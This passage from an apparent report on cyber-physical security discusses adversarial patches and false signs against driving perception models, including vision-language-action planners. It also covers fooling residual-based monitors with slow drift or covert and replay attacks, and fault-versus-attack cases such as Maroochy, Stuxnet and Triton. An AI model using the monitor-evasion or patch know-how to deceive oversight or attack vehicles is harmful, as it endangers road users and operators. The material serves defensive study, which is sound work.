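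The average loss weights each scene by how often it occurs. The worst-case loss depends instead on $A$, the set of inputs the attacker can produce, which the threat model defines. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign can produce different inputs from one who can alter the camera's data.

The table gives invented figures for a model that recognizes stop signs.

| Appearance of the sign | Share of signs on the road | Share that the model misses |
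|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0.1% |
| Dirty or faded | 9.99% | 1% |
| Carries one particular sticker | 0.01% | 100% |

With a loss of 1 for a missed sign and 0 otherwise, the average loss is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.0999 \times 0.01 + 0.0001 \times 1 \approx 0.002$$

The model misses about one sign in 500, but an adversary with the sticker can make it miss any sign they can reach. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen signs would have a 90 per cent chance of including no sign with the sticker. If the engineers halve the error on clean and dirty signs, the average loss falls by almost half, but the worst-case loss stays at 1. If they fix only the sticker problem, the average loss falls by 5 per cent, so a team that judges its work by the average has little reason to fix it.

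### Fog, noise and blur

Experiments with natural corruptions measure average loss under worse conditions than usual. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models on 12,146 recorded scenes. Most were vision-language-action models, which plan a path from camera images and are built on AI systems that process images and text. A simulator scored each four-second plan from 0 to 100.

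Scores on clear images predicted scores on degraded ones poorly. Two of the models, ReCogDrive-8B and AutoVLA, scored 90.9 and 89.5 on clear images. When the researchers halved the brightness, ReCogDrive-8B fell to 90.4 and AutoVLA to 80.4. Adding snow to the images reversed the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models.

An average can also hide large changes in individual plans. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model from their employer NVIDIA, on 1,996 scenarios with added noise, fog, darkness or glare. The heaviest noise increased the average distance between the planned path and the one actually driven from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, and shifted 70.6 per cent of the plans by more than 5 metres. The measure of shift combines the changes at all 64 points of the path, so an even shift of about 0.6 metres at every point would be enough to reach 5 metres.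 Still, most plans changed noticeably while the average error rose only slightly, presumably because some changes brought the plan closer to the real path.

### Flashing lights

A natural triggering condition can also be a means of attack. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car at night through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 and ran object detectors on the video. With the parked car's emergency lights off, the detectors identified it as a car with more than 90 per cent confidence. With the lights flashing, the confidence of three of the detectors repeatedly dropped below 40 per cent, low enough for a driving system to ignore the car.

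Feldman and colleagues describe two threat models for this weakness. In one, a distracted driver using driver assistance approaches a police car stopped in the road. In the other, an attacker turns on lights like the police car's to make a passing car fail. The physics and the detector's error are the same in both.

The researchers began the study because of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They did not have access to Tesla's detectors, so they acknowledge that the crashes may have had other technical causes. Investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of driver assistance systems that had not responded properly to emergency lights.

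### Adversarial objects in the laboratory and on the road

An adversarial object is a physical object, such as a sticker or a printed sheet, with a pattern computed to make a perception model fail. In a street test in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector recognized a person with more than 90 per cent confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when the sheet carried an adversarial pattern.

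That test used a detector on its own, whereas Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They reproduced three methods of hiding a sign from a camera and calculated the patterns using two publicly available detectors, because the manufacturers' software is secret. They drove each car past the altered stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a parking structure.

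Only two of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector (6.67 per cent) hid the sign. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent for attacks transferred between models. But both successful combinations worked in all three trials, and both hid a stop sign from the same car.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, and waited up to a minute before driving on. Three of the four cars still remembered the sign and cleared it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car might detect it, but to make the car believe in a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the car has $m$ independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works with probability $p$ each time, then

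$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden}) = p^m, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $m = 5$, a hiding attack succeeds 33 per cent of the time, and a false sign succeeds more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, the success rate of one hiding method fell from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent, even though the attacker knew everything about the detector.

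Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the car without it resisted every attack, and the car that failed to detect the stop signs had it. The trials also took place in bright sunshine at 5 miles an hour, so they provide little evidence about success rates at night or at normal speeds.

### What the rest of the car does

A missed detection doesn't always change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70 per cent misdetection without affecting the complete driving system. Such systems track objects over time, so a car that fails to detect an object for a few frames may still act correctly. *AdROD* (2026), which presents a defence against adversarial patches, notes that a car probably has to miss a stop sign over many frames before it breaks the law.

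If an attack gets through, the other safety systems matter a great deal. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated OpenPilot, which drivers can add to more than 300 models of car. They altered the perception network's outputs by amounts that earlier studies had reported for patches, rather than using real patches, so their results describe what happens after an attack has worked.

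Without safeguards, all the attacked runs ended in an accident. When the attack made the car ahead seem further away, automatic emergency braking with an independent sensor prevented every accident, but braking that relied on the same corrupted data prevented only 19 per cent. When the attack affected steering, emergency braking prevented about 40 per cent of accidents with either source of data.

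OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without any attack. Ten of these happened when the car ahead suddenly braked to a stop. Chen and colleagues explain that OpenPilot had not slowed before a curve, so it had too little distance to brake even though the collision warning went off.

### Whether robustness carries over

There is no general reason to expect a model trained to cope with fog to resist adversarial patches, or a model trained to resist patches to cope with fog. Training on foggy images reduces the average loss in fog, but an adversary can search for the errors that remain. A guarantee that a model withstands every small change to an image's pixels does not cover fog, which changes the image far more.

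Training on corrupted images has limited benefits even against natural corruptions. Fu and colleagues trained a planner on blurred and dimmed images as well as clear ones, which cut its average drop in score under those two conditions from 2.20 points to 0.38. The planner was also better at handling motion blur, which closely resembles the blur it was trained on, but it barely improved on image compression or random noise.

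*AdROD* reports a similar limit for adversarial training, which is training a model on attacked images. Training on attacks against person detection protected stop-sign detection much less than training on stop-sign attacks did.

Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to natural corruptions carries over to attacks. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested attacks on driving planners using the same dataset of recorded scenes as Fu and colleagues. A single patch design raised one planner's rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent. A planner trained on varied images resisted patches better than others but remained highly vulnerable when the attacker could alter the camera images directly. This suggests that ordinary variety in training images gives some protection against a weak attacker.

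*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a model worse at handling natural changes in its surroundings, and identifies exceptions when the simulated attacks are small. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), models learned to recognize traffic signs in snow and rain. In three of four comparisons, adversarial training did not differ significantly from plain augmentation, which adds altered images. Companies therefore have to test models separately against weather and attacks.

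### Are adversarial objects a practical risk?

One argument against worrying much about adversarial objects is that 28 of 30 attempts to use them against production cars failed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj left deliberate attacks out of their study partly because these are still largely confined to academic settings, whereas drivers meet rain, fog and glare all the time. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also remove it, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and affects human drivers too. The problem behind the Waymo recall arose at ordinary roadworks, without any attack.

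But 6.67 per cent is an average, and an attacker has no reason to pick a method at random. Someone who rented the vulnerable car could find one of the two combinations that worked every time, and other cars with the same software would probably have the same weakness. False signs may also be easier to produce than hidden ones. A sticker might attract less attention than a missing sign, because people can still read the sign and have no reason to report it.

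In a survey of practitioners in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 73.68 per cent emphasized adversarial attacks when discussing ways to attack a vehicle. Judging by the percentages, the group had only about 19 people, and their concern isn't evidence that such attacks happen on roads.

For now, natural triggering conditions deserve most of a car company's effort, because its cars are certain to meet them. Adversarial objects justify targeted tests on each production model, particularly with false signs. An independent sensor for emergency braking is also worth having, because it can still work when the main system misjudges a distance, whether or not someone caused the error deliberately. Dividing the work between safety and security teams can still leave a gap. When Feldman and colleagues reported the flashing-light problem to Tesla, the company said that adversarial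 changes to the environment were outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting security flaws. SOTIF also excludes attacks, so a company could study how police lights affect its cameras without making anyone responsible for defending against a person who uses the same lights to cause a crash.

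## Telling a fault from an attack

When a machine malfunctions, its operators usually have to act before they know whether something broke or somebody interfered. A fault calls for a repair or a restart, but after an attack, a restart may help only until the attacker gets back in the same way. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable. Conversely, a company that mistakes a worn bearing for sabotage may disconnect its network and question its staff instead of replacing the bearing.

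The right response to a fault can also hinder the response to an attack. Restarting a computer may erase evidence in its memory that an investigator needs, but the plant stays idle until the computer is restarted.

### Maroochy, 2000

In early 2000, the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, began to malfunction. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had recently installed radio-controlled computers at the 142 pumping stations. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the case, the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day until late January, when the number rose sharply.

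Because the system was new, installation errors were the obvious explanation. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked everything, but the faults continued. In *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, Abrams and Weiss cite the engineer then in charge of the shire's water and sewage, who observed that pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically. The system kept no log of its radio traffic, so nobody could tell where the changes came from.

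A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager then began recording all the radio traffic. The harmful messages seemed to come from pumping station 14, but he went there and found it working properly, with no sign of tampering. He suspected that another computer was using the station's number, so he changed the real station's number to 3. Any later message from "station 14" had to be false. Such messages arrived on 16 March, and Yager excluded them for a while, but then his computer briefly lost access to the network, and the intruder switched to number 1.

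The messages began using a new station number after an engineer blocked the old one. This was better evidence of an adversary than any of the malfunctions, because a broken station may send nonsense but doesn't change its number in response to a block. The attacks continued, and ten days later about 800,000 litres of raw sewage escaped while field crews were working the pumps by hand.

On 23 April, police stopped a car driven by Vitek Boden, Hunter Watertech's former site supervisor. The council had refused him a job. In the car they found a laptop, a two-way radio and a pumping-station computer set to number 4. The intruder had used that number earlier that evening to disable alarms at four stations. The laptop's start-up and shutdown times were consistent with the times of the attacks in Yager's log.

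Boden argued in court that malfunctions or council employees could have produced some of the messages. He pointed to three identical sets of messages sent on one day from numbers 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution blamed him only for the set from 004. Witnesses replied that maintenance staff had sent the other two while trying to undo the damage. The court convicted him in October 2001 and sentenced him to two years in prison.

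The times logged on the laptop were stronger evidence of an attack than the timing of the recovery. Abrams and Weiss report that the problems associated with the attack stopped when Boden was arrested, but Idaho National Laboratory found that the number of faults did not return to normal until October, because the damage had accumulated. Without the log, this slow recovery could have made an ordinary malfunction seem more plausible.

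### Residuals and the chi-squared test

Yager had to look for false messages himself. An automatic monitor can instead compare each sensor reading $y_k$ with the reading $\hat{y}_k$ that a model of the machine predicts. The difference is the residual, $r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$. In normal operation it consists of noise and small estimation errors, so the monitor has to decide when a residual is too large to be noise. The usual method is the chi-squared test, which raises an alarm when

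$$J_k = r_k^{T}\,\Sigma_r^{-1}\,r_k > J_{\text{th}}$$

Here $\Sigma_r$ describes how widely the residuals normally scatter and how they vary together, and $J_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold. With a single sensor, $J_k$ is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), $J_k$ follows a known distribution, so engineers can calculate the false alarm rate for any threshold. A threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm on 0.27 per cent of readings, or about every 37 seconds at ten readings a second. Raising the threshold to 3.9 reduces false alarms to one every 17 minutes, but larger errors can then go undetected.

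The calculation also assumes that successive residuals are independent. Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* that the test is widely used on residuals that are not independent, which causes more false alarms and makes attacks harder to detect.

A drone that moves along a single line shows what a residual can and can't reveal. Its estimator predicts each new position from the motor commands, then corrects the prediction by a fraction $L$ of the residual. This fraction is the estimator gain. Let $a_k$ be the error in the sensor's reading and $e_k$ the error in the estimate. Without noise,

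$$r_k = a_k - e_k, \qquad e_{k+1} = e_k + L\,r_k$$

Suppose $L = 0.5$ and the monitor raises an alarm when the residual exceeds 3 metres. If the sensor suddenly reads 10 metres too high, the first residual is 10 metres and the alarm goes off. The next two residuals are 5 and 2.5 metres. The last is below the threshold, although the sensor is still wrong by 10 metres, because the estimate has moved most of the way to the false reading. A monitor that does not store past alarms would therefore report no fault after two steps.

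Now suppose the reading drifts by $d$ metres per step, so that $a_k = dk$. Substituting this into the two equations gives

$$r_{k+1} = (1-L)\,r_k + d$$

which settles at $r = d/L$. With $d = 1$ and $L = 0.5$, the residual stays near 2 and never causes an alarm. After 100 steps, the reading is wrong by 100 metres and the estimate by about 98, so the drone is about 98 metres off its route.

A natural drift of 1 metre per step would also go undetected, but a drift of 2 metres per step would raise the residual towards 4 and set off the alarm. An adversary who knows the gain and the threshold can choose any rate below 1.5 metres per step to avoid detection.

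Noise makes the adversary's task harder. If the residual has a standard deviation of 1 metre, a steady offset of 2 metres pushes about 16 per cent of readings over the threshold, compared with 0.27 per cent when there is no offset, and a monitor that counts alarms would detect the change. The adversary can respond by slowing the drift to 0.1 metres per step, which reduces the offset to 0.2 metres and the alarm rate to about 0.32 per cent. Averaging 300 residuals would probably reveal even this drift, but by then the estimate would be wrong by about 30 metres.

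Engineers can also lower the gain. With $L = 0.1$, a drift of 1 metre per step would trigger an alarm after four steps and, if it continued, produce a residual of 10. But the estimator would rely more on its model and take longer to correct itself after a gust the model didn't predict.

### Attacks that leave no residual

A slow drift leaves a small residual, but some attacks leave none. A controller at a ground station can only compare the commands it sent with the readings it received. If an attacker alters the commands in transit, and alters the readings to fit what the model predicts from the original commands, the station can't detect the attack.

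Suppose a drone should hold its position. An attacker on the radio link changes each command so that the drone moves 1 metre east per step, and subtracts the resulting displacement from each reading. After 100 steps, the drone is 100 metres away. The station has received readings of a drone that never moved, which is what its model predicted, so the residual contains only the usual noise. If $G$ describes how the machine responds to commands, the attacker adds $a_u$ to the commands and

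$$a_y = -G\,a_u$$

to the readings. Control engineers call this a covert attack. It requires access to commands and readings and a good model of the machine. A broken part is very unlikely to imitate it, because two errors would have to cancel at every step.

A replay attack needs less knowledge. The attacker records readings while the machine runs steadily, then plays them back while sending harmful commands. In a zero-dynamics attack, the attacker doesn't alter the readings but chooses commands whose effects the sensors don't register, at least for a while. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats covert, replay and zero-dynamics attacks as one family, because in each case the readings received are ones that a healthy machine could have produced under the commands sent.

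### Stuxnet

The best-known use of replay outside a laboratory was Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin at high speed to separate uranium isotopes. An early version closed valves so that pressure built up in the centrifuges, while feeding the control system recordings of normal readings. A later version repeatedly changed the rotors' speed.

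Centrifuges of this type often broke even without sabotage, so additional breakages could easily pass for poor manufacture or handling. International inspectors could count how many were out of service in late 2009 and early 2010, but they couldn't tell why from the count alone. Iran has published little about how its engineers explained the losses at the time.

Stuxnet's code showed that it was an attack. It searched for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers and attached equipment, and did not interfere with other installations. It also falsified the plant's readings, and no accident produces a program that does both. A vibration or pressure sensor wired separately from the infected controllers might have revealed the problem sooner, since its readings would not have matched the recordings Stuxnet played back.

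### A second detector at the plant

Xue and colleagues keep the usual detector at the controller and add a second at the machine, where the real readings and the arriving commands are available. The second detector uses a copy of the controller to calculate a command from the real readings, then compares it with the command that arrived.

In the covert attack on the hovering drone, the ground station receives readings that show the drone in the right place, so it sends no correction. The copy on board receives the true position, 20 metres too far east after 20 steps, and calculates a command to fly west. The command that arrives would move the drone further east, so the added detector raises an alarm.

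A sensor fault has the opposite effect. If the sensor breaks and reports a position 20 metres too far east, the ground station and the copy on board both receive that reading and calculate the same command. The detector on board stays silent, while the one at the ground station raises an alarm because the reading doesn't fit the model of the drone. This leads to a simple rule:

| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the plant | Diagnosis |
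|---|---|---|
| no | no | neither |
| yes | no | fault |
| no | yes | stealthy attack |
| yes | yes | fault and attack |

The evidence for this scheme comes from simulations of a simplified model of a drone's motion. A covert attack triggered only the detector at the plant, a fault triggered only the one at the controller, and a covert attack combined with a fault triggered both. A replay attack combined with a fault triggered only the detector at the plant, because the recorded readings hid the fault. Operators who trusted the table would have dealt with the attack and missed the fault.

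The scheme assumes that a linear model describes the machine and that the noise is Gaussian. The copy of the controller also needs the real controller's target, so Xue and colleagues limit their work to targets that are zero or follow a fixed pattern. A drone on a preset route might qualify, but not one whose operator keeps changing the route in flight.

The labels "fault" and "attack" can also be misleading, because the detectors respond to where a disturbance enters the loop and have no information about intent. Spoofing a drone's satellite signal corrupts the reading before it reaches either detector, so the scheme would at best report a fault. A defective radio that garbles commands could look like an attack. The scheme would have had difficulty with Stuxnet too, because Stuxnet ran on the plant's own controllers and could have fed its recordings to a detector there.

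Li and colleagues, who include two of the developers of the dual-detector scheme, put the idea on a more general mathematical footing. They show that the effects of faults and attacks mix in the data at the control station but are easier to separate in the data at the plant. They propose three arrangements:

- **Both detectors at the plant.** One estimator supplies both residuals, so this takes little extra computation. The plant must know the controller's target.
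- **One detector at each end.** The plant checks for attacks and reports the result over a well-encrypted link to the control station, which checks for faults.
- **A hidden correction.** The plant adds its own correction to each incoming command and never transmits it. An attacker who knows the machine's model but not the correction would struggle to forge consistent readings, so the control station can check for attacks itself. This suits targets that change in real time.

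These arrangements also assume a known linear model and an attacker who works through the links between the plant and the control station. The hidden-correction scheme stops checking for attacks once it has found a fault. Li and colleagues defend this as realistic and sufficient for engineering purposes, but it seems too optimistic if an adversary waits for a breakdown or obstructs repairs as the intruders in Poland did.

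An adversary can also make an attack look like a fault. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the readings sent to the control station, then cancels the effect of this change on the commands that come back. The machine runs normally and the detector at the plant raises no alarm, but the control station receives many fault alarms. This attack counts as a fault under the rule in the table. The false alarms do damage if operators respond by slowing production or switching to a backup mode that performs worse.

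### Comparing measurements with software logs

Another approach is to trace a suspicious value through the computers that handle it. Ahsan and colleagues developed such a method for networks of small energy sources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. Many faults in these networks go undetected. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit in a solar array may not produce enough current to melt a fuse.

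The method compares the value of each measurement at the device, in the network packet that carried it, and in the log of the management software. If all three agree but the value is abnormal, the equipment is probably faulty. If the packet differs from the device, somebody may have injected false data on the way. If the measurement arrives intact and then changes unexpectedly inside the management software, somebody may have corrupted the computer's memory.

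To find where such a change could occur, the software traces which variables depend on the measurement and shows them as a graph. In the first case study, it reduced this graph from 57 points to 41 by removing unimportant ones. A human analyst then picks out the paths relevant to the incident and draws the conclusion.

| Case | True cause | What the records contained | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
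| 1 | fault | the same abnormal value in all three | fault |
| 2 | false data on the network | a packet that differed from the device | false data |
| 3 | memory corruption | normal measurements, then an unexpected value in the program | memory corruption |
| 4 | memory corruption | slightly unusual measurements, then an unexpected value in the program | memory corruption |
| 5 | fault, plus a slightly altered packet | a packet that differed from the device | false data |

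In the fourth case, looking inside the program helped because the measurements alone would have suggested a fault. In the fifth, the device had a real fault and reported an abnormal value of 1,972,302, which an attacker then lowered by about 4 per cent in the packet. The three records no longer agreed, so the rule for recognizing a fault did not apply, and the analyst blamed false data. That diagnosis was correct but incomplete, and would have left the faulty device in service. Checking the device's value against its own history, whether or not the packet matched, would also have revealed the fault.

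Ahsan and colleagues constructed the events in all five cases, so the cases illustrate how the method works but don't give an error rate. The method also needs good records from before the incident. Noise can make a normal value look abnormal, and a missing log can hide the decisive discrepancy.

### Triton, 2017

In June 2017, a safety system shut down part of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such systems are separate from the computers that run the process, and they stop it if pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. According to people who later worked on the case, the manufacturer examined the equipment and attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault. The plant restarted.

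In August, several safety controllers tripped and the plant shut down again. This time investigators looked beyond the controllers and found malicious software, now known as Triton, on a workstation engineers used to program them. The attackers had been trying to change the controllers' code. Each controller had three processors that checked one another, and when their code did not match, the controller entered its safe state.

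The redundancy therefore worked as a defence, though probably by luck, since the attackers are unlikely to have wanted to reveal themselves by stopping the plant. But a defective circuit board can also produce a mismatch between processors, so the error message looked like a sign of a hardware fault. Because of the mistaken diagnosis in June, the attackers stayed in the network for about two more months, with access to the system that was supposed to prevent an explosion.

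The unfamiliar program on the workstation showed in August that the system had been attacked. Searching that workstation in June and comparing the code in the controllers with a trusted copy might have revealed the attack then. Testing the returned hardware could only show whether it worked. If it did, that was a reason to keep looking, because a trip still needs an explanation when the safety controller has no defect and the process is not dangerous.

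### Oldsmar, 2021

People first mistook the attacks in Maroochy and at the Saudi plant for faults, but in Oldsmar, Florida, they may have mistaken a fault for an attack. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), an operator at the city's water treatment plant noticed his mouse cursor move at 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021. He wasn't alarmed, because supervisors often connected remotely. At 1:30 p.m. the cursor moved again and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that regulates acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back.

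KPBS (2021) reported that the county sheriff said the incident was clearly the act of someone trying to harm others. He and city officials also said the public had never been in danger, because alarms would have detected the change in acidity and the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. The incident became a standard example of an attack on public infrastructure.

Two years later, Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that there had been no attack. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reports his account that an employee clicked the wrong buttons and then alerted his superiors. Braithwaite said the FBI had reached the same conclusion after four months.

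The FBI's statements are more cautious. It told CyberScoop that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) also reports that the FBI found no evidence of a cyberattack. The FBI did not blame the employee in either statement. As with the disputed Hong Kong drone show, failing to find an attacker does not establish that the cause was innocent.

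The strength of the FBI's finding depends on what records the plant kept. If its computers had logged every remote connection, the lack of an entry at 1:30 p.m. would almost rule out an outsider. If the logs were incomplete, a missing entry would be much weaker evidence. Idaho National Laboratory, which published its analysis before the FBI's statements, thought that an intruder had very likely exploited weak password practices and an outdated version of Windows. Those weaknesses would have made an attack possible, but they are not evidence that one took place.

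If the plant had logged where each remote session came from and, separately, the clicks on its own mouse, those records would probably have shown whether the change came from outside. Finding out who made it would have been harder, because the staff shared usernames and passwords. Individual accounts with a second login step would have made an intrusion less likely and helped to clear or identify an employee.

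## When safety and security measures conflict

A second login step might have kept an intruder out of Oldsmar's water plant, but it might also have delayed an operator correcting a dangerous setting. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from medicine, where passwords protect patients' data but hinder staff in an emergency.

### Four relations

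Safety and security measures don't always conflict. Kolb and colleagues distinguish four relations between them, which they take from *A survey of approaches combining safety and security for industrial control systems* (Kriaa, Pietre-Cambacedes and colleagues, 2015).

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | one property requires the other | a driverless car isn't safe if an outsider can operate its brakes |
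| Mutual reinforcement | a measure for one also helps the other | a check that rejects unstable drone settings stops typing mistakes and some attacks |
| Antagonism | a measure for one harms the other | a drone that lands whenever it loses its satellite signal is easier to steal |
| Independence | neither affects the other | encrypting customers' addresses has no effect on a drone's propeller guards |

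The same security measure can prevent one hazard and create another. Requiring signed commands makes a drone safer by blocking forged ones, but an expired key could make the drone ignore a genuine order to land.

*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found far more work on how security affects safety than on how safety affects security, and very little on measures that help both. Safety measures can weaken security when, for example, an attacker exploits an emergency stop or a safe state.

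### Doors that must open after a crash

A car door should resist thieves, but after a crash it should let the occupants out and rescuers in. Kolb and colleagues analyse the same conflict in a building, where a locked door traps people in a fire and an unlocked one admits burglars. Let $U$ mean that the car is unlocked, $C$ that it has crashed and $T$ that a thief is trying the handle. With $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", the two harms are

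$$\text{trapped} = C \land \lnot U, \qquad \text{theft} = T \land U$$

If a car's doors are always locked, occupants can be trapped after a crash, and if they are always unlocked, a thief can get in. A crash sensor removes most of this conflict by unlocking the doors only when it detects an impact. The occupants are then trapped only if the sensor misses a crash. But a thief now has a reason to fake a crash, much as intruders in a building may set off a fire alarm to release a lock.

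Suppose the car has three crash sensors that fail independently, and each misses 1 per cent of crashes. The rule for combining their signals determines how much of the remaining risk falls on the occupants and how much on the owner.

| The doors unlock when | Crashes missed | Sensors a thief must fool |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor detects a crash | 0.0001% | 1 |
| two of the three do | 0.03% | 2 |
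| all three do | 2.97% | 3 |

Unlocking the doors when two out of three sensors detect a crash seems like a reasonable compromise, although a severe crash could damage several sensors at once. A mechanical handle on the inside is better for most occupants, because it works without sensors and a thief outside can't reach it. It doesn't help an unconscious driver, so rescuers still need the automatic unlocking.

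### Poland, August 2023

Polish trains make an emergency stop when their radios receive a signal called radio-stop. Over a weekend in late August 2023, unauthorized signals halted or delayed nearly 100 trains in the north-west and north-east of the country, according to PAP's *No indication of Russian role in train interference says security official*. The following Tuesday, further signals stopped 25 passenger trains in four regions, according to TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms*.

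Police arrested two men, one of them a police officer, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). They were suspected only in the incidents near Białystok, where radio signals halted five passenger trains and a freight train. Associated Press' *Poland is investigating disruptions to train traffic from unauthorized radio signals* notes that the railway is the main route for military aid to Ukraine and that the Russian anthem could reportedly be heard on some of the signals. But according to PAP, a Polish security official told a radio station that he could not conclude that Russia was behind the incidents or say what the motive was.

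The radio-stop signal had no encryption or authentication, according to Security Affairs' *Poland's authorities investigate a hacking attack on country's railways*, so a train could not distinguish a dispatcher's signal from an unauthorized one. Schneier (2023), in *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*, quotes a security researcher who said that people had discussed the weakness publicly for years. An expert quoted in Industrial Cyber's *Cyber hackers target Polish rail network, cause operational disruptions* said that several hundred unauthorized signals are usually sent each year. He added that radio-stop can only brake trains within range, and cannot change trackside signals or routes.

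The design makes sense as protection against faults. A driver or dispatcher who sees an obstruction may have only seconds to warn every train nearby. Because radio-stop requires no password, list of trains or connection to a computer network, very few breakdowns can prevent it from working. A false alarm delays the trains by only a few minutes.

The same reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let $q$ be the probability that a signal is genuine, $L$ the harm from ignoring a genuine one and $c$ the cost of an unnecessary stop. A train should stop if

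$$qL > c$$

Suppose that $L$ is 10,000 times $c$, and that a railway receives 300 false signals for every genuine one. Then $q = 1/301$, and the expected harm from ignoring a signal is about 33 times the cost of stopping. The driver should therefore brake at every signal, so anyone who sends a false one will stop the train.

Pranksters and saboteurs send false stop signals because trains obey them, so making an emergency stop more dependable also makes it more rewarding to misuse. Stray interference, by contrast, would produce false alarms at the same rate whether or not trains obeyed them. If false signals outnumbered genuine ones by more than 10,000 to one, drivers would have reason to ignore all stop signals, including genuine ones, which could be much worse than the delays caused by false alarms.

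Radio-stop is also easier to misuse because it works at a distance. Hackaday's *Polish Railways Fall Victim To Cheap Radio Attack* (2023) contrasts it with a passenger's emergency brake, which only someone on the train can pull. A person with a transmitter can be anywhere within range and is harder to catch.

Replacing the system has taken years, partly because a new signal is useless to a train with an old radio. Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi* puts the cost of new radios at about 200 million zlotys, most of it to be paid by train operators. In January 2025, Poland's infrastructure ministry reported that the railway was replacing 500 old radio sets and planned to study a signal that would be harder to imitate (Ministerstwo Infrastruktury, 2025). The railway could not switch off the old radio-stop completely until digital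 radio was running, and it could give no date for that. According to PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026), the digital system began operating on its first lines in December 2025, and an extension in February 2026 was to bring it to a total of about 1,500 kilometres.

### The safe state as a target

Sources disagree on whether the false stops endangered anyone. The head of the company that manages the tracks said they did not. In Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok*, he explains that the dispatcher and driver check by radio whether the alarm was genuine, and that if it wasn't, trains move again within minutes. But Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) says in *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* that a 57-year-old man arrested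 in Wrocław in April 2025 had risked a large-scale disaster by using radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on the city's bridges.

Each statement can be true of some stops. A halt on open track with signals behind it is probably harmless. On a bridge, passengers who get impatient and climb out have nowhere safe to go. An attacker who can choose where the train stops can therefore make a usually safe state dangerous.

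Even a harmless stop makes the machine unavailable. If false stops occur at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour of running and each takes $r$ hours to clear, a train spends a share

$$\frac{\lambda r}{1 + \lambda r}$$

of its time standing still. With one false stop per hour of running, that share is 9 per cent if recovery takes six minutes and 50 per cent if it takes an hour. Faster recovery thus takes away much of what an attacker gains, and it does so without making the emergency stop any less sensitive. It is harder to achieve when hundreds of machines stop together, as robotaxis did in Wuhan.

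A more secure radio doesn't necessarily prevent attackers from stopping trains either. Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026) reports that trains all over Germany stood still for about two hours on the evening of 23 June 2026 after a digital communication system failed. Stopping was the cautious response. But where losing the radio stops the trains, an attacker who can't forge a stop signal may be able to stop them by jamming the radio.

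Security teams can also choose the wrong safe state. They usually respond to an intrusion by isolating the infected computer, or by switching it off and restoring a backup. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that neither response is necessarily safe for a larger system that depends on that computer. A drone, for example, has to land before its flight computer is isolated or switched off.

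### Fast patches and slow recertification

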